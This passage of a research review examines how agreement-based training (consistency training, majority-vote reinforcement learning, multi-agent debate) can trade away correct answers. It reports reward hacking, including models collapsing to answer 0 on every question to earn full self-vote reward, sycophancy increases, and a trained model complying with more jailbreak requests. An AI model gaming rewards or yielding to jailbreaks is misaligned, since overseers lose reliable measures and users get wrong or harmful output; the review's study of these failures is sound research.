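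Africa and Mani also suggest that agreement strengthens faults that take the same form every time and weakens those that vary. They found that the training answers from a small model and a large one differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. At 70 billion parameters, however, the five methods increased reward hacking by an average of 23 points, and it rose or stayed level in all ten runs. The researchers think larger models may game tasks more coherently, but ten runs are too few to settle this.

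The effect on sycophancy depended heavily on the model's earlier training. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. On the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had further trained with human feedback, the average change was −0.2 points. The researchers therefore recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards. This comparison did not include ACT or BCT, so it does not show that instruction tuning makes those two methods safe.

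### Correct cues lose influence too

If a model would answer C by itself and the user correctly suggests B, the model may give the better answer when the prompt includes the suggestion. Training it to match its answer without the suggestion then teaches it to give the worse one. This can happen even in a model with no fault.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured this loss in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Besides BCT and ACT, they used AttCT, which matches how strongly each part of the model attends to each token, and RMCT, which rewards the model for giving the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

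All four made wrong suggestions less effective. Of the questions that the original models answered correctly without a cue, a wrong suggestion switched Gemma to the suggested answer on 49 per cent and Llama on 56 per cent. After training, these figures ranged from 9 to 26 per cent for Gemma and 4 to 35 per cent for Llama. Accuracy without a cue fell by at most 5 points.

The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong both before and after training when given no cue, and added a cue suggesting either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer.

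| Model and method | Correct suggestion: before → after | Wrong suggestion: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

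In every row, the correct suggestion lost about as much influence as the wrong one. Earlier evaluations of these methods could not have shown this because they used only wrong suggestions.

The training targets help explain this. Of the 1,213 cues, 239 named the correct answer. Gemma's clean answer was wrong for 144 of those, and Llama's was wrong for 114. In each of these cases, BCT trained the model to keep its wrong answer after the user had given it the right one. The other methods create the same incentive, since ignoring the cue completely would satisfy all four objectives.

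The models did not learn to recognise bad advice in general. Every training cue came before the question, and the methods worked best on cues in that position. When the cue came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its influence, and BCT made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before. Training also weakened the effect of cues without removing the route by which they reached the answer. Gupta and colleagues traced this route to a few attention heads, small parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Resetting these heads to their state without the cue corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the errors that cues still caused after training, compared with at most 12 per cent for randomly chosen heads.

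RMCT looks best at resisting wrong suggestions, but it came close to collapse on Gemma. Without a cue in the prompt, the trained model answered D to 54 per cent of the questions, and a model that always answers D is never misled by a suggestion of A, B or C. At higher learning rates, RMCT made Gemma give the same answer to nearly every question, and the researchers excluded those versions. On Llama, RMCT's advantage remained after the researchers accounted for any preference among answer letters.

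### Is losing good cues levelling down?

On a single question where the user is right and the model's own answer is wrong, the training levels down. The wrapped prompt, which includes the user's suggestion, used to produce a correct answer and no longer does, and the clean answer is no better than before. Whether the training as a whole levels down depends on whether the model could have kept those correct answers while still resisting wrong suggestions.

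Advocates of consistency training could reply that the model never deserved credit for the correct answers it gave by following suggestions. Irpan and colleagues describe the cues as irrelevant, and a model that agrees with whatever the user proposes is right only when the user is. The table partly supports this reply. Before training, the models followed correct suggestions only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones on the same questions, so training could not have removed much judgement.

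Suggestions can help even a model that can't tell right ones from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly by itself and adopts 60 per cent of all suggestions, right or wrong. If users are right 80 per cent of the time, they suggest the correct answer to 40 of the 50 questions the model would get wrong, and it corrects 24 of them. They suggest a wrong answer to 10 of the questions it would get right, and it switches to the wrong answer on 6 of them. Its score rises to 68. If users are right only 20 per cent of the time, its score falls to 32. Ignoring every suggestion gives 50 in both cases. A model that adopts right and wrong suggestions at the same rate therefore gains from them when its users are right more often than it is.

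In the training data of Gupta and colleagues, the cues were right 20 per cent of the time, while the models' own answers were right 45 and 53 per cent of the time. Ignoring the cues was therefore the best simple policy for those questions, but it would be a poor one for an assistant whose users are experts in their own field. A model loses no useful information by ignoring text meant only to get round a refusal, because such text has no helpful version.

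Gupta and colleagues tried a version of BCT that used the correct answers, to see whether a model could keep following good cues. The training target was the clean answer when that was right and the correct answer when only the cue was right. Questions where both were wrong were dropped. Across all cue positions, ordinary BCT reduced how often Gemma followed correct suggestions by 38 points and wrong ones by 30. The new version reduced these rates by 24 and 23 points, so it preserved more of the benefit of good cues but protected less against bad ones. On Llama, it did not clearly reduce how often the model followed wrong suggestions.

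For these two models, the gain and the loss seem to come from the same change, so this looks more like a transfer than levelling down. That may be a limit of the training rather than of language models. The models had to give a letter without working through the problem, so they had little chance to check a suggestion. Gupta and colleagues cite another study that used cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Its models kept their performance when the cue was right. But they also cite Tang and Khanna, who used a target equivalent to BCT's on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and found that these agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer. Reasoning and a larger model are therefore not enough to prevent the loss when the target is still the clean answer.

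Ignoring context can also do harm outside question-answering. Gautam and colleagues trained a model to disregard biographical facts that led it to adopt the persona of Hitler. BCT stopped it from adopting any of 44 personas and preserved its good behaviour when the facts described benign figures. A method that matched activations in another part of the network also stopped the role-play, but it made the model behave worse in those benign cases.

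In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its work. BCT almost eliminated its displays of frustration, while the three methods that matched internal states made them worse. But the calmer model also complied with 87 per cent of harmful requests in a jailbreak test, up from 49 per cent, apparently because it had learned to keep engaging under pressure. The training target was better than the behaviour it replaced, but the damage appeared in behaviour that the training had not compared. General capability tests did not reveal this damage. The researchers report that scores on samples of two such tests stayed within 0.02 per cent of the original model's after every kind of training.

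## Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with itself

Training a model to ignore misleading cues compares its answers to two prompts and uses one answer as the target for the other. Other methods use only one prompt. The model answers it many times, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one. The sampled answers are the components, and nothing marks any of them as better than the rest. Developers like this approach because they can train on problems that have no answer key.

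### Sample, vote, reward, update

Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs more probable when they earn a high reward and less probable when they earn a low one. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from comparing the model's final answer with a known correct one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the known answer with a vote. Each training step has four parts:

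1. The model answers each of 16 questions 32 times.
2. A program finds the most common final answer to each question.
3. Every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
4. An update makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable.

The next step uses the updated model, so the votes change as the model does. At about the same time, Zuo and colleagues proposed much the same procedure, called *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions from the test it will be evaluated on, without their answers.

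Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. A vote of three picks the right answer if at least two of the samples are right, which has a probability of

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

The wrong answer therefore wins 64.8 per cent of the time. A bigger vote makes this worse: with 15 samples, the wrong answer wins about 79 per cent of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, under which the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as samples are added, provided that they are independent and each is right with a probability above 0.5. Below 0.5, with a single rival answer, the chance approaches 0. (A right answer at 0.4 would usually win if the other 0.6 were spread over many different wrong answers.)

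Suppose each round of training makes the model give every answer as often as a vote among three of its own answers would have picked it. Real updates are smaller and noisier, but on average they change the model in the same direction.

| Round | Right answer starts at 0.40 | Right answer starts at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
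| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Training levels down in the first case, because the model loses its correct answers and gains nothing, and levels up in the second. If a test had 30 questions of the first kind and 70 of the second, the model's accuracy would rise from 54 to 70 per cent, even though it would no longer answer any of the first 30 correctly. Without an answer key, the developer could not tell the two kinds apart, since in both the leading answer starts with 60 per cent of the samples.

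### The collapse proposition

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state this tendency as a proposition. It concerns a single question, x, for which y* is the answer the model is most likely to give. The model samples n answers, the most common one gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Training follows the gradient of the usual objective,

expected reward − λ × KL(current model, original model)

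where the second term penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The proposition is that the probability of y* converges to 1 as training proceeds. If y* is wrong, the outcome is reward hacking.

Strictly, the penalty prevents full convergence. If the vote always picked y*, and the model originally gave it with probability p, the best achievable probability would be

p × e^(1/λ) ÷ (p × e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

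For p = 0.6 and λ = 1, this is about 0.80. At the weight of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, its difference from 1 is negligible. The proposition also leaves out chance. A vote over few samples sometimes picks an answer other than y*, and an early run of such votes can change which answer is most probable.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues call the result "model collapse", but a model that always gives each question the answer it originally gave most often may still be right on most questions. It would earn the same full reward if it collapsed fully, giving one answer to every question, or if it answered every question correctly. Which of the three training produces therefore depends on which is easiest to learn.

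### Early gains, then one answer for everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition questions that were not in those sets. At its peak, training with voting roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. With two of the training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with the correct answers.

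The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the final level reached by that training, and then fell sharply. The reward jumped at the same point. The model had begun to write a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to every question. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier sets also ended in collapse.

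When the researchers applied the method to only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model settled on one answer per question and its accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples for a question agree, they get the same reward, so there is nothing left to reinforce. The researchers suggest that a large training set keeps supplying questions on which the samples still disagree, and that this pushes the model towards a shortcut that works for every question.

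In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it was given a problem about how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another problem, about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both answers received full reward because all the other sampled answers were also 0.

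The model could evidently still do at least some of the science. The vote compared only final answers, so training had degraded those and left the working above them intact. Of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained this way, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains.

Agreement can rise faster than accuracy well before a model reaches this state. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 questions, once with votes as the reward signal and once with the correct answers, and tracked the share of samples that gave the most common answer. That share rose much faster with votes. Once it stopped rising, at around step 125, accuracy levelled off too.

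Voting still raised accuracy on those questions from 7.5 to 22.1 per cent, so in this experiment it produced a net gain, though a smaller one than was possible. The model trained on the correct answers reached 62.7 per cent, but that comparison is unfair to voting because those were the answers to the test questions.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Voting works surprisingly well, given that the vote is often wrong on hard problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at many questions together. A training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to a single network. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong votes matter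 only if their errors push the network in the same direction.

An update is a long list of small changes, so it has a direction and a length. If B updates have a typical length s, and ρ measures how closely their directions match on average, the length of their sum is given by

length² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

When Wilson and colleagues started training Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ was 0.022 for updates based on correct answers, on questions where the majority was right, and 0.0004 or less for the errors that voting introduced. In a batch of 256, the useful updates accumulate to about 41 times the length of a single update, while the errors mostly cancel and add up to only about 17 times that length.

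On five models, the expected update from voting pointed in the same direction as the one from correct answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82 per cent of them. The collapse proposition cannot account for this because it treats each question separately.

The cancellation depends on the errors being unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30 per cent of correct rewards at random, the direction of the update did not change. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short incorrect ones ruined it. They expect voting to fail on widespread misconceptions, and on questions that training revisits until the errors build up. A model that has started to answer 0 to everything makes the same mistake on every question, so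 its errors should also add up.

Their result also describes only single updates. The update directions matched at every stage of training they examined, but the model trained on correct answers still ended up giving better majority-vote answers to new questions. Small differences seem to accumulate over many steps.

### Which answer wins

TTRL often trains on a small test set over and over, which gives errors on individual questions more chance to build up. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied how each question locks into one answer, which they define as that answer reaching a probability of 95 per cent. Their simplest law covers a question with two leading answers that start close together:

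chance that the runner-up wins = Φᶜ(gap ÷ (σ√η))

The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' starting probabilities, η is the size of the training steps and σ measures the noise from the votes. Φᶜ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. In one simulated example with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30 per cent of the time. Under the law, it would win about 15 per cent of the time if the steps were a quarter of the size. As the steps shrink towards zero, the favourite's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent, as the collapse proposition predicts.

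This version of the law assumes that each answer has its own adjustable number. In a real network the answers share parameters, so making unpopular answers less likely can also lower the probability of one of the top two answers more than the other. The second most likely answer can then overtake the first without any luck. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and included them in their predictions.

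The researchers tested the predictions by training three models on multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts, fixed in advance, predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. They also continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 questions that had locked in switched to another answer. However, each answer was a single token with no written reasoning, and training changed only a small set of added parameters. Long mathematical solutions might behave differently. The law predicts which answer will win, but not whether that answer is correct.

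Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual mathematics problems through TTRL in models that do write out their reasoning. Across three models and two test sets, the models could solve 21.6 per cent of the problems before training but answered them less accurately afterwards. Only 0.7 per cent of the problems went from unsolved to solved. Most of the overall gain came from models becoming more reliable on problems they could already solve.

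The damage was worst in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the model got worse at 53.8 per cent of the problems and newly learned 0.2 per cent. On the problems where it ended up doing badly, the correct answer at first received about 58 per cent of the votes, but almost none by the last third of training.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rise in the model's overall accuracy on MATH-500, from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. Lin and colleagues put the average loss on the damaged problems at 63 percentage points. For overall accuracy to still rise by 8 points, the remaining problems would have had to gain about 91 points each, which cannot be right if the model newly learned almost none of them. The two measures may be based on different definitions of accuracy. Many problems could plausibly be damaged while average accuracy rises, as in the worked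 example, but the true number of damaged problems is uncertain.

### Taking the label from somewhere else

The simplest fix is to stop the votes from changing as the model changes. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, then stored the results and used them as training targets. Training was much more stable than with live voting, and accuracy was comparable. As with the fixed targets in consistency training, the model still learns a wrong answer when the target is wrong. But the targets no longer shift towards the model's new answers, so a model that always answers 0 gets no reward on a problem unless 0 won the original vote.

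Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried a compromise that takes the votes from a slowly updated teacher. The teacher is a running average of the model's past versions, so it improves with the model but does not immediately copy a new shortcut. A second method rewords each question and uses the vote on each version to reward answers to the other. A third combines the two. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training with each reward.

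| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Vote on the other wording | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

All three methods beat ordinary voting on the first three tests, by 1 to 5 points, and training stayed stable. On AIME, the hardest test, all three did slightly worse, but it has so few questions that the difference could be chance. Combining the methods was not clearly better than using one.

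Both methods still reward collapse. A model that answers 0 to both wordings agrees with itself, and a slow teacher will eventually learn to answer 0 too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue only that the methods make these shortcuts harder to reach.

Swapping votes between wordings could also level down. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.7 on one wording and 0.4 on the other, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote of three answers then produces a correct label 78 per cent of the time for the first wording and 35 per cent for the second. After the swap, the accuracy of the better wording's labels falls from 78 to 35 per cent, while the worse wording's labels improve by the same amount. Results for whole tests do not show how often this happens.

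Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed CoVo, a method that considers the reasoning as well as the answer. It gives a higher reward when the intermediate steps point towards the model's own final answer instead of another sampled answer. It could penalise a solution whose steps lead to 68.4 grams but whose final answer is 0, as long as 68.4 is still the final answer in some other sample. Once the final answer is 0 in every sample, CoVo can't detect the mismatch because it has no other answer to compare the steps with. On MATH-500, CoVo beat TTRL by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on three models.

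### Noticing when correct answers vanish

Early stopping can prevent collapse, but it needs some problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset, with labels, and stopped training when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same time, so stopping there preserved nearly all of the gain. It would not fix individual problems on which the model had already settled on a wrong answer.

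Lin and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no answer key. They used the *flip rate*, which is how often the winning answer to a problem changes from one step to the next. While Llama's votes on MATH-500 were still flipping, 41.1 per cent of its samples were correct. After the flipping stopped, only 3.3 per cent were. Their method, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes:

- While the winner keeps changing, it reduces the reward for matching it.
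- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- If a problem was once contested but now has a dominant answer, it skips some of the updates on that problem.

The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
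| Qwen3 4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

On Llama, the share of problems that got worse fell from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent, by the same uncertain measure as before. The 60.2 per cent figure also differs from the 53.8 per cent that the paper gives elsewhere. The largest gain for Qwen2.5, from 15.6 to 24.1 per cent on AIME 2025, is only two or three more problems out of 30.

TTRL-Guard can protect a correct answer only while the model still gives it fairly often. Lin and colleagues found it most useful for problems that the model initially solved 30 to 70 per cent of the time. TTRL-Guard also cannot distinguish a correct minority answer from an incorrect one, so it may slow useful training on problems where the majority answer is right.

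Yang, Xia and colleagues used a similar signal, giving less weight to questions whose samples contain very few distinct answers. Together with votes weighted by the model's confidence, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three tests by about 2 points over TTRL.

### Starting from questions the model can answer

Voting amplifies the answers a model already prefers, so it should work better when those answers are usually right. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. The model did not collapse even after three passes through the data, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on the whole set with correct answers. They could choose the easy problems without an answer key by picking those on which the original model's samples agreed most. However, this filter may also keep problems that the model gets wrong with great confidence.

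Rahman and colleagues improved the model instead. Llama 3.2 3B gained nothing from majority voting until they trained it on worked solutions with full reasoning. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. The researchers had checked that the worked solutions had correct final answers, so this fix brings back some of the outside supervision that voting was meant to replace.

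## Debates and teams in which a stronger model gives way

When several language models, here called *agents*, discuss a question, one may know much more than the others, whereas one model's repeated answers to the same question differ only by chance. Levelling down occurs if a stronger agent gives up a correct answer to agree with weaker ones, and the weaker ones gain nothing. This can happen without training, because an instruction to take account of the other agents' answers is enough to create an agreement objective.

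### Debating to agree and debating before a judge

In a debate towards consensus, each agent first answers the question alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning before answering again. After a few rounds, the group adopts the most common answer.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) note in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that researchers first proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems, with the arguments exposing contradictions for a judge to weigh. In this kind of debate, the debaters don't need to agree, and one that gives way too early deprives the judge of an argument. Judges also make mistakes. In an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna, which Wynn and colleagues describe, the judge often chose a false answer stated with confidence and emotion over a true one stated calmly.

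*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of settling a debate. The debaters were Qwen3-32B and the slightly weaker Llama 3.3 70B. They answered questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Test and debaters | Better model alone | Debate without a judge | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, one Qwen and one Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% | 86.5% |
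| CommonsenseQA, two Qwens and one Llama | 85.5% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, one Qwen and one Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% | 72.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, two Qwens and one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% | 74.2% |

On CommonsenseQA, the mixed pair without a judge did 4.5 points worse than Qwen alone. When only one of the two started with the right answer, 80 per cent of their debates did not end with both right. The judge helped most in debates between two agents, perhaps partly because a vote between two agents who still disagree is a tie. The judge was also a copy of Qwen, so the stronger model had extra influence on the result. The debaters had the same instructions with or without a judge, so the experiment does not test debates in which the agents set out to oppose each other.

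The researchers also told the debaters how agreeable to be, on an eight-level scale. The mixed pair's accuracy on CommonsenseQA ranged from 79.0 to 82.1 per cent. It was highest when both agents were told to think independently, but even then the pair did worse than Qwen alone.

### Mixed groups before and after a debate

Wynn and colleagues studied debates in which models of clearly different strength tried to reach consensus. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6 per cent alone, Llama 3.1 8B 55.6 and Mistral 7B 34.0. The researchers put them in groups of three and compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

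| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
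| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 comparisons, including all seven on CommonsenseQA. Some of the changes are small enough to be chance, since each test used samples of 100 questions and was repeated five times. Only one group, made up of two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Llama, scored higher after debate than its strongest member did alone, and it did so on GSM8K.

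Much of the shortfall existed before the models debated. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals scored 65.8 per cent on MMLU by voting alone, 17 points below GPT-4o-mini, because the two weaker models could outvote it. Debate lowered the score by another 7 points. In a group of one Llama and two Mistrals, debate lowered the score to 28.0 per cent, below even Mistral's score alone.

In many groups, accuracy kept falling from round to round, most clearly on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Across all rounds, agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and some that kept a right answer in the first round abandoned it in the second.

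Counts of switches can exaggerate the harm, because a strong model has more right answers to lose. If a model is right on 80 of 100 questions and switches a tenth of its answers at random, it loses 8 right answers and gains at most 2. The fall in group accuracy shows a net loss, but it doesn't prove that the other agents' arguments caused it, because a model may also change its answer just from being asked again.

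### How many answers change anyway

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often that happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. For 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed, the researchers had each copy answer again under three separate conditions. Copies changed their answers 37.0 per cent of the time when they reconsidered without any information about the others, 46.9 per cent when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6 per cent when they also saw the others' reasoning.

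Seeing the other agents therefore added only 10 to 14 percentage points to a rate that was already high. The model was unsure about these questions, so the rate for all questions would be lower. The rate also varied between models, from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

Hao and colleagues then looked at copies that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone. After seeing only the others' answers, these copies adopted one of them 29 per cent of the time. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Nearly half of the copies that were wrong had no right answer to adopt, which may have limited the number of corrections.

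To compare correction with harm fairly, the researchers adjusted for how many agents supported each copy's first answer. They found that giving way helped more often than it harmed when a right answer was visible. Wrong copies that could see at least one right answer switched to a right one 33 per cent of the time, while right copies switched to a wrong one 24 per cent of the time. When copies could also read the reasoning, the rates were 40 and 32 per cent.

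However, debate did not make the group more accurate. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was 77.35 per cent accurate both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate made the vote right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107, and it used 57 per cent more tokens. The agents were all the same model and debated for only one round, so the study provides a control that the experiments with mixed groups lack, but it does not test what happens to a stronger model.

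### Why debate can leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation for results like this. In their model, an agent gives a weight to each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. Let p be its chance of giving the right answer, s its total weight, n the number of answers it reads and c the number of those that are right. Then

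new p = (s × p + c) ÷ (s + n)

If the agents whose answers an agent reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of c is n × p, and the expected new p equals the current p. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. For example, an agent with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one is right 60 per cent of the time. If it reads five answers from agents like itself, on average three will be right, which would change the weights to 9 and 6 and leave its chance of being right at 60 per cent. In a particular debate, that chance could rise to 73 per cent if all five answers are right, or fall to 40 per cent if all five are wrong.

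This makes debate unhelpful on average, and agreement can then remove the benefit of voting. If five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time. If they debate until they all give the same answer, and each is still right 60 per cent of the time, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time.

In experiments by Choi and colleagues, voting without debate was more accurate on average than debating and then voting. Over seven tests, a single Qwen2.5 7B agent averaged 72.1 per cent, while a vote among five averaged 76.9 per cent without debate, 73.8 after two rounds of debate and 70.5 after five. A single Llama 3.1 8B agent averaged 62.0 per cent, while a vote among five averaged 72.4 per cent without debate, 69.3 after two rounds and 67.6 after five. Qwen's loss after two rounds came entirely from an arithmetic test, on which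 accuracy fell from 99 to 76 per cent. Its average on the other six tests was as high with debate as without.

The theorem assumes that the agents are equally good on average, so it does not cover a strong agent among weak ones. The updating rule can still be applied to such a group. Suppose one agent has weights of 8 and 2 on the right and wrong answers, two others have weights of 4 and 6, and all three read all three answers.

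| | Stronger agent | Each weaker agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 80.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| After one round | 73.8% | 43.1% | 53.3% |
| After one round, if the weaker agents start with weights of 40 and 60 | 73.8% | 40.4% | 51.5% |

In the second row, the stronger agent loses as much as the two weaker agents gain together, so the effect is a transfer. In the third row, the weaker agents are wrong just as often but much more confident. They hardly learn from the stronger agent, but they still mislead it as before. If the weaker agents never changed their answers, this would be pure levelling down.

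The rule's most doubtful assumption is that every answer counts equally, whatever the reasoning behind it. An agent that can recognise a good argument should do better. Choi and colleagues themselves got better results from debates in which right answers had more influence than wrong ones.

Logic puzzles are a good test of debate because an agent can check each step of an argument. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Debate raised the average accuracy of individual agents from 35 to 77 per cent on four-character puzzles and from 23 to 45 per cent on eight-character puzzles. These gains were measured against the agents' first answers, so some of the improvement may have come from going through the puzzle again, one character at a time.

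Some models resisted a mistaken majority better than others. When most of the group was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0 per cent. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite managed 3.6 per cent in one of the groups. When most of the group was right, every model ended up right at least 97 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest agent's reasoning limits what a group can achieve.

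### Teams that know who the expert is

A stronger agent might lose influence simply because nobody knows it is stronger. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this by telling some teams who their expert was. Four agents, with no assigned roles or leader, gave their opinions separately, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted.

The first experiments used three exercises with which psychologists study human teams. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. Only one agent on each team received the information behind the correct ranking. The agents were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, copies of GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. A ranking's error is the total number of places by which its items differ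 from their correct positions.

| Exercise | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Pappu and colleagues divide a team's shortfall into two parts. The *identification gap* is how much better the team does once it knows who the expert is, and the *leveraging gap* is how far it still falls short of the expert. On the two survival exercises, nearly all of the shortfall was a leveraging gap. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their best member when they know who it is. Teams of four experts using the same procedure did about as well as one expert (last column), which rules out discussion itself as the cause of the errors.

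The discussion transcripts suggest what went wrong. In one, an expert explained that the portable heater should rank low because the crew would land on the sunlit side of the Moon in heated spacesuits. Another agent called these points valid but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

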